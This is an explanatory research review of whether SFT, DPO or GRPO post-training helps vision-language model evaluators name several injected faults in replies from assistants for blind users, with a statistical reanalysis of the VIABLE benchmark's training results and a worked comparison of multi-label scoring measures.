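# Can post-training improve language model evaluators at diagnosing multiple faults in outputs?

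## What fault diagnosis asks of an evaluator, and how evaluators are trained

A model-based evaluator, often called a judge in papers, is a language model that assesses another model's output. Some evaluators are vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Developers use evaluators when simpler ways of grading don't work. In its guide to building evaluations, Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever a test allows it, because string matching is fast and highly reliable, but many tasks have no string to match. People can grade almost anything, but few developers can afford to have them read every output.

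Most evaluators score an answer or pick the better of two. Listing what is wrong with an output is more demanding. Researchers disagree about whether post-training (further training of an already capable model, in this case on faulty outputs with known labels) makes evaluators better at this, especially when an output has several faults. Some experiments showed large gains, but one of the most direct showed almost none.

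### Scoring, choosing and diagnosing

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing evaluators of assistants for blind and low-vision people. In one case, a blind user asks an assistant about the scene in front of the camera. The reply should mention a seating area that the camera shows, but it leaves this out and falsely says that the path is safe.

An evaluator can score this reply, say 2 out of 5, or compare it with a second reply and pick the better one. To diagnose the reply, the evaluator has to name its faults, which here are an omission and a false assurance of safety.

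*RealMath-Eval* (2026) links choosing to collecting preferences for training, and scoring to work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. Neither job requires the evaluator to know why a reply is bad. An evaluator could prefer the reply that mentions the seating area merely because that reply is longer. When Zhao and colleagues paired good answers with padded versions of them, three of the five open-source evaluators they tested picked the padded version in more than half the pairs.

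Diagnosis leaves less room for that kind of luck because there are many more possible answers. Let $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_K\}$ be a fixed list of fault codes, called a taxonomy. Given a question, any images and a reply, the evaluator returns a set $\hat{Y} \subseteq C$, and the diagnosis is right when $\hat{Y}$ equals the labelled set $Y$. *VIABLE* has twelve codes in four groups, for perception, cognition, action and interaction. In the example, $Y$ = {P4, A1}. P4, "Evidence Omission", covers a failure to report critical visible information, and A1, "Safety Violation", covers risky advice and missing warnings. Twelve codes have 4,096 subsets, but the benchmark's instructions allow only one or two codes, or a separate answer for "no significant fault", which leaves 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 possible diagnoses. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the choice between two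 replies as a function with two possible values.

Fault taxonomies vary with the system under study. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri et al. (2025) examined 150 traces, the step-by-step records of a system's run, and identified 14 ways in which teams of language model agents fail. Their list, MAST, has become a common starting point. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that a model should derive fault categories from each system's own traces instead of using a general list, because systems differ in their tools, roles and subject matter. A taxonomy made this way passes only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that were not used to build it.

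The wording of a fault code matters too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project on testing AI agents, has an evaluator read an agent's whole run and shortlist up to three of twelve fault codes, with one citation as evidence for each. The team measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the code for agents running out of time, the original short description gave a kappa of 0.48. A more elaborate description, which told the evaluator to rank this code above others, gave 0 because the evaluator never picked it.

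### What a list of faults is good for

The most obvious use of the codes is debugging. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), writing about agents for IT operations, point out that engineers cannot tell from a success rate alone where a system fails or how to fix it. Programs can also use the codes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* lists several that read an agent's traces: verifiers that rank competing attempts, optimisers that rewrite the agent after failed runs, and monitors that inspect a run before an action takes effect.

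A diagnosis can also guide a second attempt. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested this on 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Restarting the task up to three times repaired 6.90% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer before each new attempt repaired 4.29%, and giving it a separate critic's comments repaired 3.73%, so general feedback did worse than a plain retry. The researchers then had an evaluator check each step for four kinds of fault, stop the run at a suspicious step and give an instruction matched to the fault. For example, it asked an agent that was repeating itself to take an action that makes progress. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.15% of the failures, while resuming from a random step without such an instruction repaired 3.73%. Because the experiment tested the choice of step and the matched instruction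 together, it does not show how much of the gain came from identifying the fault and how much from locating it.

Evaluators are also used to train other models. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained an evaluator to choose between answers, then used its choices to train a second model. That model improved more than it did when trained on choices made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A list of faults could give the model more information than a choice does, but it would also pass on the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator overlooked omissions, for example, the model would not be rewarded for mentioning the seating area.

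### Where the labels come from

Training and testing an evaluator both require outputs with known faults. These faults can be natural, meaning a model made them on its own and annotators labelled them afterwards, or injected, meaning someone deliberately added them to a good output.

Labelling naturally occurring faults takes a long time. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software engineering expertise label traces of agents doing web research and software repair. A first pass took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and verification brought the total to about two hours. They found 841 faults in 148 traces, or 5.68 per trace, so a long run typically contains several faults. These faults were not entirely natural, because the researchers added output limits and other constraints to the software tasks to provoke more of them.

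Annotators also disagree, and they have more to disagree about when each run can receive several codes. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three people independently marked every applicable category for each failed run. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. A fourth person then reviewed everything and could overrule the others. The final set differed from the union of the three original sets in 113 of 536 runs, about 21%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* instead takes the union of two annotators' labels as the truth. The choice of rule matters because a union rule would have given the evaluator a different answer to learn in those 113 runs of Luan's.

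Using models as annotators is cheaper than using people, but models also disagree. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same agent failures, and their agreement on the type of fault ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. Human experts had to settle the conflicts.

Rare faults are another difficulty. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, then checked how many of those labels appeared in smaller samples. Fifty runs covered every broad category but only about 81% of the detailed labels, and 2,000 runs still sometimes missed one. A training set of naturally occurring faults will therefore contain very few examples of some types, however carefully people label it.

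Injecting faults avoids both the cost and the rarity. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a good answer, human-written definitions of the faults and a few examples, and had it rewrite the answer to contain one or two chosen faults while leaving the rest alone. In the example, the rewrite dropped the seating area and added the false assurance. Because the faults were chosen before the text was written, nobody had to label them afterwards. The team made 222,073 diagnosis items from 10,595 question-and-answer pairs, far more than people could annotate at two hours each.

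Two of the project's own researchers audited 200 items and found the intended fault in 94.8% of them and an unintended fault in 6.8%. The realism of the injected faults is harder to audit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that faults in ordinary use may be subtler and more entangled than injected ones. A model instructed to write faults may also leave surface cues, which are regularities in the text that let an evaluator predict the label without finding the fault.

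### Turning labels into training

Three methods cover most of the work on training evaluators. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer over another. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. For the seating-area reply, the training records for all three methods could share the same input: the camera frames, the user's question, the faulty reply and the twelve definitions.

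| Method | What the record adds to the input |
|---|---|
| SFT | Target answer: P4, A1 |
| DPO | Chosen answer: P4, A1. Rejected answer: A1, C2 |
| GRPO | The labelled set {P4, A1}, plus a rule that turns any answer into a reward |

**SFT.** Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the target answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$ after reading $x$. Over a training set $D$, the loss is

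$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over records. A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, so $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which makes the target answer more probable. In the example, that answer is only a few tokens long. The record doesn't mark where the seating area is in the frames or which words of the reply are false, so the model has to learn the link between picture, reply and code from many such records. Yu and colleagues used richer targets, with a written analysis before the verdict.

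**DPO.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss that uses a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to the same input:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

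Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues began with the usual aim of training a model to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while staying close to the reference model. They showed that the best model satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same input. DPO can therefore use the model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model.

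At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of "P4, A1" and halves that of "A1, C2". With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yu and colleagues used, the loss falls to about 0.626. It would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer's probability halved and the rejected answer's dropped to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the right diagnosis less likely. Yu and colleagues added a small amount of the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which counteracts this.

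What an evaluator learns from a pair depends on the rejected answer. In the table, the rejected answer is A1 with C2 ("Unjustified Inference", the code for speculation presented as fact). An evaluator could easily give this answer if it noticed the false assurance, filed it under two codes and never checked the frames for anything missing. Training on the pair pushes the model towards P4 and away from C2. The pair is slightly unfair, because "the path is safe" arguably is an unjustified inference, and the label omits C2 only because nobody set out to inject it. A rejected answer of A1 alone would avoid that problem and would train the model not to stop too early. Yu and colleagues used their model's own mistakes as rejected answers instead of writing them by hand. They took items on which GPT-4o had failed to give a consistent and correct verdict, sampled six judgments per item from their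 SFT-trained model, and paired correct judgments with incorrect ones.

**GRPO.** *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics. The model samples a group of answers to one input, and a reward function or reward model scores each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Suppose an evaluator answers the seating-area case four times, only one answer is {P4, A1}, and the reward is 1 for the exact set and 0 for anything else. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per input than related methods,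 since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per input.

The same experiments suggest that GRPO may not teach an evaluator a new skill. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of questions for which most of a model's sampled answers were right, but not the share for which at least one was right. The researchers concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities. If diagnosis works the same way, GRPO could help an evaluator that detects the missing seating area one time in ten, but would give little help to one that never detects it.

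## An experiment in which post-training barely helped

Zhao and colleagues trained one evaluator with SFT and then with DPO, using replies into which they had injected faults. Before training, the evaluator named both faults in fewer than 4% of the replies that had two. After training, it did slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues report the experiment in only one paragraph and two table rows, so much of the information needed to judge it is in their description of the benchmark.

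### The clips, the codes and the prompt

The benchmark, which the team published in May 2026, uses three collections of short videos with questions and good answers:

- WAD has 2,014 clips of outdoor walking. It comes from *WalkVLM* (2025), in which Yuan, Zhang and colleagues worked on walking guidance for visually impaired people.
- VisAssist has 5,376 indoor clips with questions about objects and scenes. Visually impaired people filmed them, and Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VisAssist*, report that the footage has unusual framing, motion blur and frequent gaps in what it shows.
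- VIA-EgoDex has 3,205 close-up clips of hands handling objects, seen from the wearer's viewpoint. Zhao's team built it from an existing video collection, EgoDex. They turned that collection's action labels into a record of how hands and objects move, then had a vision-language model write questions and answers from the record.

The "good" answers in VIA-EgoDex therefore also come from a model. One describes a left hand steadying a takeaway cup while the right hand twists off the lid.

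The team used these 10,595 clips to make 100,050 samples with one injected fault and 122,023 with two, or about 21 samples per clip. In one sample, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed "closes" to "opens again", which made the reply contradict itself. The two-fault samples combine codes from different groups, as in the seating-area example, which pairs a perception fault with an action fault.

| Group | Code | What it covers |
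|---|---|---|
| Perception | P1 Entity / Attribute Error | An object that isn't there, or the wrong type, number or state |
| | P2 Spatial Mapping Error | A wrong position or direction |
| | P3 OCR / Detail Miss | Misread text, or a small critical detail overlooked |
| | P4 Evidence Omission | Silence about critical information in view |
| Cognition | C1 Temporal / Step Error | A missing step, or steps in the wrong order |
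| | C2 Unjustified Inference | A guess presented as fact |
| | C3 Internal Contradiction | Two statements in the reply that conflict |
| Action | A1 Safety Violation | Risky advice, or no warning where the user needs one |
| | A2 Non-actionable Guidance | Nothing concrete for the user to do |
| | A3 Proactive Clarification Failure | A definite answer to a blurry or ambiguous scene |
| Interaction | I1 Redundant Output | Irrelevant or repeated content |
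| | I2 Truncated Output | A reply that stops before the essential information |

The evaluator receives the frames, the user's question, the reply and a one-line definition of each code. It must return one or two codes, with the most severe fault first, or N if there is no significant fault, without any explanation.

Every diagnosis sample contains at least one injected fault, so N is never the right answer. On one-fault samples, the team counted a diagnosis as correct if it included the injected code, even if the evaluator also named a second, wrong code. On two-fault samples, they reported exact-set accuracy, the share of replies in which the evaluator named both injected codes and nothing else, and at-least-one accuracy, the share in which it named one or both.

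### Seven evaluators before training

The team tested two proprietary models and five open-source ones. The scores below are percentages over all samples in the three collections.

| Evaluator | One fault | Two faults, exact set | Two faults, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6 | 20.6 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9 | 15.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 3.7 | 46.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0 | 3.4 | 45.7 |
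| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1 | 2.8 | 42.5 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6 | 2.4 | 40.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9 | 1.2 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest on all three measures but missed the injected fault in nearly half of the one-fault samples. With at most two codes allowed, it named at least one injected fault in 78.9% of the two-fault samples and both in 20.6%, so it named only one in 58.3%. Kimi-VL-A3B scored below 16.7% on one-fault samples, the score expected from picking two codes at random.

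Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the faults but was less accurate than GPT-5.4 at finding them, so any familiarity with its own way of writing faults wasn't enough to make it the more accurate model.

Both proprietary models did worst on VisAssist, where GPT-5.4 reached 14.7% exact-set accuracy, compared with 25.2% on WAD and 24.2% on VIA-EgoDex. Footage quality may be part of the reason. Gao and colleagues found that leading multimodal models could not tell missing information from poor filming, and so invented things that could endanger the user.

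Even the two proprietary models had difficulty with the codes P4 (omission), C3 (contradiction) and A3 (failure to ask for clarification). To find an omission, an evaluator has to work out what a good reply would have mentioned and then notice that it isn't there. To find A3, it has to decide that the footage is too unclear to support the answer. The difficulty with C3 is more surprising, because an evaluator can often find a contradiction by comparing two sentences of the reply, without looking at the video. Difficulty seeing the video therefore can't fully explain the low scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these three codes need separate checks of completeness, logical consistency and the need to ask the user something.

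### Training Qwen3-VL-8B

The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the open-source evaluators. They held out 20% of the benchmark and drew training examples from the rest, mixing one-fault and two-fault samples from all three collections. They tried SFT with 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples and kept 10,000, which worked best. They then applied DPO to the SFT-trained model.

The table compares the untrained ("raw") model with the two trained versions on 20% of the benchmark, apparently the held-out part. Accuracies are percentages.

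| Measure | Collection | Samples | Raw | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | WAD | 3,618 | 24.90 | 24.90 | 24.57 |
| | VisAssist | 10,613 | 23.65 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 5,769 | 25.85 | 26.59 | 26.35 |
| Two faults, exact set | WAD | 3,978 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| | VisAssist | 9,875 | 2.75 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 10,593 | 5.18 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Two faults, at least one | WAD | 3,978 | 51.46 | 48.16 | 48.01 |
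| | VisAssist | 9,875 | 43.72 | 43.41 | 43.38 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 10,593 | 47.89 | 47.54 | 47.23 |

On one-fault samples, the largest gain from post-training was 0.74 percentage points. On two-fault samples, all twelve changes were decreases. Across the three collections, the raw model named exactly the right pair in about 901 of 24,446 samples, the SFT model in about 808 and the DPO model in about 809. DPO changed the SFT model's scores by at most 0.44 points.

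These scores are far below what a better evaluator can achieve with the same prompt. GPT-5.4, with no training on the benchmark, scored 28 points higher than the raw Qwen model on one-fault samples in the main test.

### Whether the changes exceed sampling error

Several of the changes are so small that they could come from the choice of test samples. The authors report no standard errors, but a rough test needs only the scores and the sample counts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. If an evaluator gets a share $p$ of $n$ samples right, the standard error of that share is

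$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the standard error of the difference between evaluators A and B is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}.$$

A difference of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the two evaluators were equally good.

Exact-set accuracy on VisAssist fell from 2.75% to 2.15% after SFT. With 9,875 samples, the standard errors of these two figures are about 0.165 and 0.146 points, and the standard error of the difference is 0.22, so the fall of 0.60 points is 2.7 standard errors. After DPO, the fall from the raw score is 3.1 standard errors. At-least-one accuracy on WAD also fell by more than noise would easily explain, by 2.9 standard errors after SFT and 3.1 after DPO. The other fourteen changes, including every change on one-fault samples, are within about one standard error of zero.

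With eighteen comparisons, about one would be expected to cross the 1.96 threshold by chance even if training had done nothing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that a comparison of several models should correct for this and also pair their results question by question. A strict correction divides the 5% error rate by eighteen, which raises the threshold to about 3.0 standard errors. Both falls after DPO pass this higher threshold, and both falls after SFT narrowly miss it. The DPO model started as the SFT model, so its results do not independently confirm the SFT model's.

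A paired test would probably be more sensitive, because all three versions of Qwen diagnosed the same replies and probably found many of the same ones easy or hard. The formula above does not account for this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score alone. If that holds here, the standard errors shrink by about 30%. The four notable falls are then between 3.9 and 4.4 standard errors, and the other changes stay below 1.5. An exact paired test would need the diagnosis that each version gave for each sample.

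Shared clips work in the other direction. The formula treats every sample as independent, but samples from one clip share their frames and most of their wording, so an evaluator that misreads the clip may fail on all of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and more than three times as large on another. For clips with $m$ samples each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the scores of samples from the same clip, his correction amounts to multiplying the standard error by

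$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The size of the correction depends on how the team split the data. If they set aside whole clips, the VisAssist test has about nine two-fault samples per clip. A modest correlation of 0.2 within clips would then multiply the unpaired standard error by about 1.6, and even the fall of 3.1 standard errors would no longer be significant at the usual threshold. If they drew samples at random, most test clips contribute only a few, and the same correlation would increase the standard error by less than a fifth.

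The evidence against a large benefit from training is much stronger than the evidence that training did harm, which is moderate at best. On one-fault samples, the unpaired 95% intervals for SFT allow a gain of at most 1.4 points on VisAssist, 2.0 on WAD and 2.3 on VIA-EgoDex. Doubling all the standard errors to allow for shared clips would still rule out gains above about four points.

Another irregularity in the paper suggests some caution about very small differences. Untrained GPT-5.4 had an exact-set accuracy on VIA-EgoDex of 24.24% in the main test but 16.84% on the 20% subset, a gap of nearly 18 standard errors. The subset doesn't seem to be harder in general, because untrained Qwen scored about the same on both (5.21% and 5.18%). GPT-5.4's settings may have changed between the two runs, but the paper doesn't discuss the gap. Qwen's scores agree to within half a point on every measure,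 but most of the changes after training are also smaller than that.

### The authors' inference and what it depends on

Zhao and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in one place than in another. In the paragraph on training, they write that the bottleneck is "not merely label supervision", which leaves open that more or better labels would help. At the start of the next section, they write that it is "likely not label supervision", which comes close to ruling labels out. This stronger version motivates the remedy that takes up much of the paper, a procedure that gives the evaluator visual tools and a sequence of checks.

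The weaker version is reasonable. Training on ten thousand labelled examples barely changed the scores, so labels in this form were clearly not sufficient. The stronger version also assumes that the training run was a fair test of what a model can learn from labels.

The most useful missing number is the trained model's accuracy on its own training examples. If the SFT model diagnosed 90% of them correctly but scored 25% on new ones, it would have memorised its examples without learning to recognise the faults, and larger or more varied training data might fix that. If it also scored 25% on the training examples, it would have failed to learn from the labels, perhaps because the run was too short or the learning rate too low, and its failure on new samples would be very weak evidence about the labels.

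The authors don't report the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, whether they updated the whole model or only a small part of it, or whether training changed the part that processes images. Whether the image-processing part changed could matter a great deal for the perception codes. If it stayed fixed and its output left out the seating area, training the rest of the model could not recover that information.

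The two interaction codes give some reason to suspect that the training was weak. A truncated reply breaks off early, and a redundant one is padded, by 114 to 138 characters on average in the benchmark's test of length bias. An evaluator can detect both without the video, and the paper's own remedy checks for them using text alone. Thousands of examples should teach an evaluator to spot a reply that stops in the middle, unless it could already do so. The paper breaks accuracy down by code only for untrained evaluators, so training may have produced no gains on these two codes, or losses on other codes may have offset the gains.

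It is also unclear whether 10,000 examples were enough. That was the largest number the team tried and it worked best, but it was less than 6% of the roughly 178,000 samples left after the hold-out. Without scores for the smaller runs, readers can't tell whether accuracy was still rising or had levelled off.

The team did not report how it built the preference pairs for DPO. If the rejected answers were random wrong codes, the SFT model may already have assigned most of them low probability, leaving little for DPO to improve. That would fit the small difference between the SFT and DPO scores, but so would many other explanations.

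The paper also doesn't specify whether the training and test sets shared clips. The one-fault test samples total exactly 20,000, which weakly suggests that they did, because a round total is easier to reach by drawing individual samples than by setting aside whole clips. If so, the trained models had an advantage, since they had already seen some of the test scenes with other faults, and their lack of improvement would be even more striking.

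The scores could miss real learning if training changed the number of codes in each answer. One-fault examples may have taught the model to stop after a single code. It would then lose its unpenalized second guess on one-fault samples and could never be exactly right on two-fault samples, so all three scores could stay flat or fall even if its first guess improved. Counting the codes in the raw and trained models' answers would test this, but the paper doesn't report these counts. It links to a public repository of data and code, which may include some of these details.

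Finally, the team trained only one base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which began with very low accuracy on two-fault samples. A stronger model that already finds both faults in a fifth of them might respond differently to the same examples. The authors list fine-tuning for this kind of assistance, and optimisation with preferences or reinforcement learning, as future work.

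## How several faults are scored, and what the low scores mean

Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B found the injected fault in 24.6% of the one-fault replies but named both faults in only 3.7% of the two-fault replies. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52.6% and 20.6%. Most of the difference comes from the scoring, because exact-set accuracy requires the model to find two faults, while one-fault accuracy requires only one. The lower scores therefore don't by themselves show that a second fault makes the first harder to find.

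### Six measures on one example

Suppose an evaluator diagnoses four replies, each with two labelled faults.

| Reply | Labelled | Named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P4, A1 | P4, A1 | Both faults found |
| 2 | P4, A2 | A1, A2 | One found, one false alarm |
| 3 | P1, A1 | A1 | One found |
| 4 | P4, A2 | P1, A1 | None found, two false alarms |

Exact-set accuracy is 25% because only the first diagnosis matches its labels exactly. The second and third diagnoses get no more credit than the fourth, which is why *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) calls exact-set accuracy a very strict measure. At-least-one accuracy is 75%.

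The other four measures count codes instead of replies. A true positive (TP) is a labelled code that the evaluator named, a false positive (FP) is a code it named that isn't in the labels, and a false negative (FN) is a labelled code it missed. The example has 4 true positives, 3 false positives and 4 false negatives.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{8} = 50\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{4}{7} = 57.1\%$$

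Recall is the share of labelled faults that the evaluator found, and precision is the share of its accusations that were right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of counts, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{8}{15} = 53.3\%.$$

This is micro-F1, which pools the counts over all codes. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual codes. Here the four codes score 0% (P1), 50% (P4), 66.7% (A1) and 66.7% (A2), so macro-F1 is 45.8%. Macro-F1 is more sensitive to rare faults, since P1 makes up one in eight labelled faults but has a quarter of the weight in the average.

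The same four diagnoses therefore score from 25% to 75%. The score is higher still if each code is treated as a separate yes-or-no question. With twelve codes and four replies there are 48 questions, and the evaluator answers 41 correctly, or 85.4%. But an evaluator that never named a fault would score 83.3%. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025) reports a classifier with about 97% accuracy by this measure and about 31% exact-set accuracy.

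### What guessing would score

An evaluator that picked two of *VIABLE*'s twelve codes at random would score 16.7% (2/12) on one-fault replies. On two-fault replies, it would name both faults 1.5% of the time, because only one of the 66 possible pairs is correct. It would name at least one fault 31.8% of the time (21/66), because 45 of the pairs contain neither.

Kimi-VL-A3B scored below chance on one-fault replies and on both two-fault measures, where it got 1.2% and 28.0%. It may have often used only one of its guesses, since a single random code would find the fault in a one-fault reply just 8.3% of the time. The other four open-source evaluators were slightly above chance. The best of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, beat chance by 8 points on one-fault replies and by 2 points on exact sets.

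Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. In *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures*, Metz, Spolaôr and colleagues (2015) proposed a slightly better one. It ignores the input and always predicts the same few labels, choosing the most common ones and predicting as many as the average example has. On ten popular datasets, they found that 12.8% of published results were no better than this baseline. If the two most common codes in *VIABLE* made up a quarter of the injected faults, an evaluator that always named those two would match Qwen's one-fault score without reading the replies. Zhao and colleagues do not report this baseline.

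### Recall with one fault and with two

The published scores are enough to work out how many individual faults each evaluator found. Let $h$ be the number of labelled faults named in a two-fault reply, so $h$ is 0, 1 or 2. Per-fault recall is the average of $h$ divided by 2, and the average of $h$ equals $P(h \geq 1) + P(h = 2)$. The first term is at-least-one accuracy. The second is exact-set accuracy, because an evaluator that may name only two codes and gets two hits has named nothing else. So

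$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{exact-set accuracy} + \text{at-least-one accuracy}}{2}.$$

For GPT-5.4, this gives (20.6 + 78.9)/2, or about 49.8%, compared with 52.6% on one-fault replies. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it gives 25.3%, compared with 24.6%. The table shows all seven evaluators, with two predictions of exact-set accuracy explained below. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluator | One-fault accuracy | Two-fault recall | Exact set, observed | Recall squared | Two-code model |
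|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.9 | 41.9 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6 | 25.3 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.0 | 24.6 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 23.1 | 22.7 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 21.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 14.9 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The open-source evaluators found about the same share of faults whether a reply had one or two. The two proprietary models found a somewhat smaller share when there were two. The overall averages slightly understate GPT-5.4's drop because VisAssist, its hardest collection, supplies 53% of the one-fault samples but only 40% of the two-fault ones. With two faults, its recall was 0.4 points higher on WAD, 5.9 points lower on VisAssist and 3.5 points lower on VIA-EgoDex. If both settings had the same mix of collections, its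 overall drop would be 3.8 points instead of 2.8. Both figures are much smaller than the 32-point gap between its one-fault and exact-set scores.

### Whether one fault hides another

An evaluator that notices one fault, such as dangerous advice, might still stop looking and miss another, such as an omission. A natural test is to compare exact-set accuracy with recall squared, which is the accuracy expected if finding one fault were independent of finding the other. All seven evaluators scored below their expected accuracy, which was 24.8% for GPT-5.4 and 6.4% for Qwen.

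The limit of two codes can produce this shortfall even if neither fault hides the other. For example, a random pair of the twelve codes contains any given fault with probability 1/6, so if the two faults were found independently, exact-set accuracy would be 1/36, or 2.8%. The true figure is 1.5%, because after one guess names a fault, only one guess is left to find the other among the remaining eleven codes. A false alarm also uses up one of the two guesses.

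A simple model extends this reasoning to evaluators that do better than chance. Suppose an evaluator always names two codes, and give each labelled code a weight $w$ and every other code a weight of 1. The probability of naming a pair is proportional to the product of its two weights. When a reply has one fault, 11 pairs contain it and 55 do not, so

$$\text{one-fault accuracy} = \frac{11w}{11w+55} = \frac{w}{w+5}.$$

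GPT-5.4's 52.6% corresponds to a $w$ of about 5.5. When a reply has two faults, one pair contains both, 20 pairs contain one and 45 contain neither, so

$$\text{exact-set accuracy} = \frac{w^2}{w^2+20w+45}.$$

If $w$ stays the same, meaning that a second fault doesn't make the first harder to notice, GPT-5.4 should score 16.5%. It scored 20.6%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other evaluators. None of the seven evaluators scored more than about 0.1 points below its prediction, although the calculation uses only their one-fault scores. The calculation also accounts for GPT-5.4's lower recall on VisAssist, where it predicts 43.8% and the actual recall was 43.7%.

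The model is crude because it treats all codes and replies as equally difficult, whereas an evaluator may find both faults in an easy reply and neither in a hard one. That would raise exact-set accuracy and could offset some of the effect of one fault hiding another. Qwen's results also vary by collection. It scored 2.1% on WAD, where the model predicts 3.5%, and 5.2% on VIA-EgoDex, where the model predicts 3.7%. Still, the low exact-set scores could occur even if neither fault hid the other, because an evaluator that finds each fault about a quarter of the time will rarely find two in the same reply.

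### The trained evaluators again

A strict measure can also hide progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing measures, and that smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. Exact-set accuracy is an all-or-nothing measure. In the two-code model, raising one-fault accuracy from 25% to 35% raises exact-set accuracy only from 3.4% to 6.8%, while raising one-fault accuracy from 50% to 60% adds nearly 8 points. A training method could therefore help a weak evaluator find many more faults but barely change its exact-set score.

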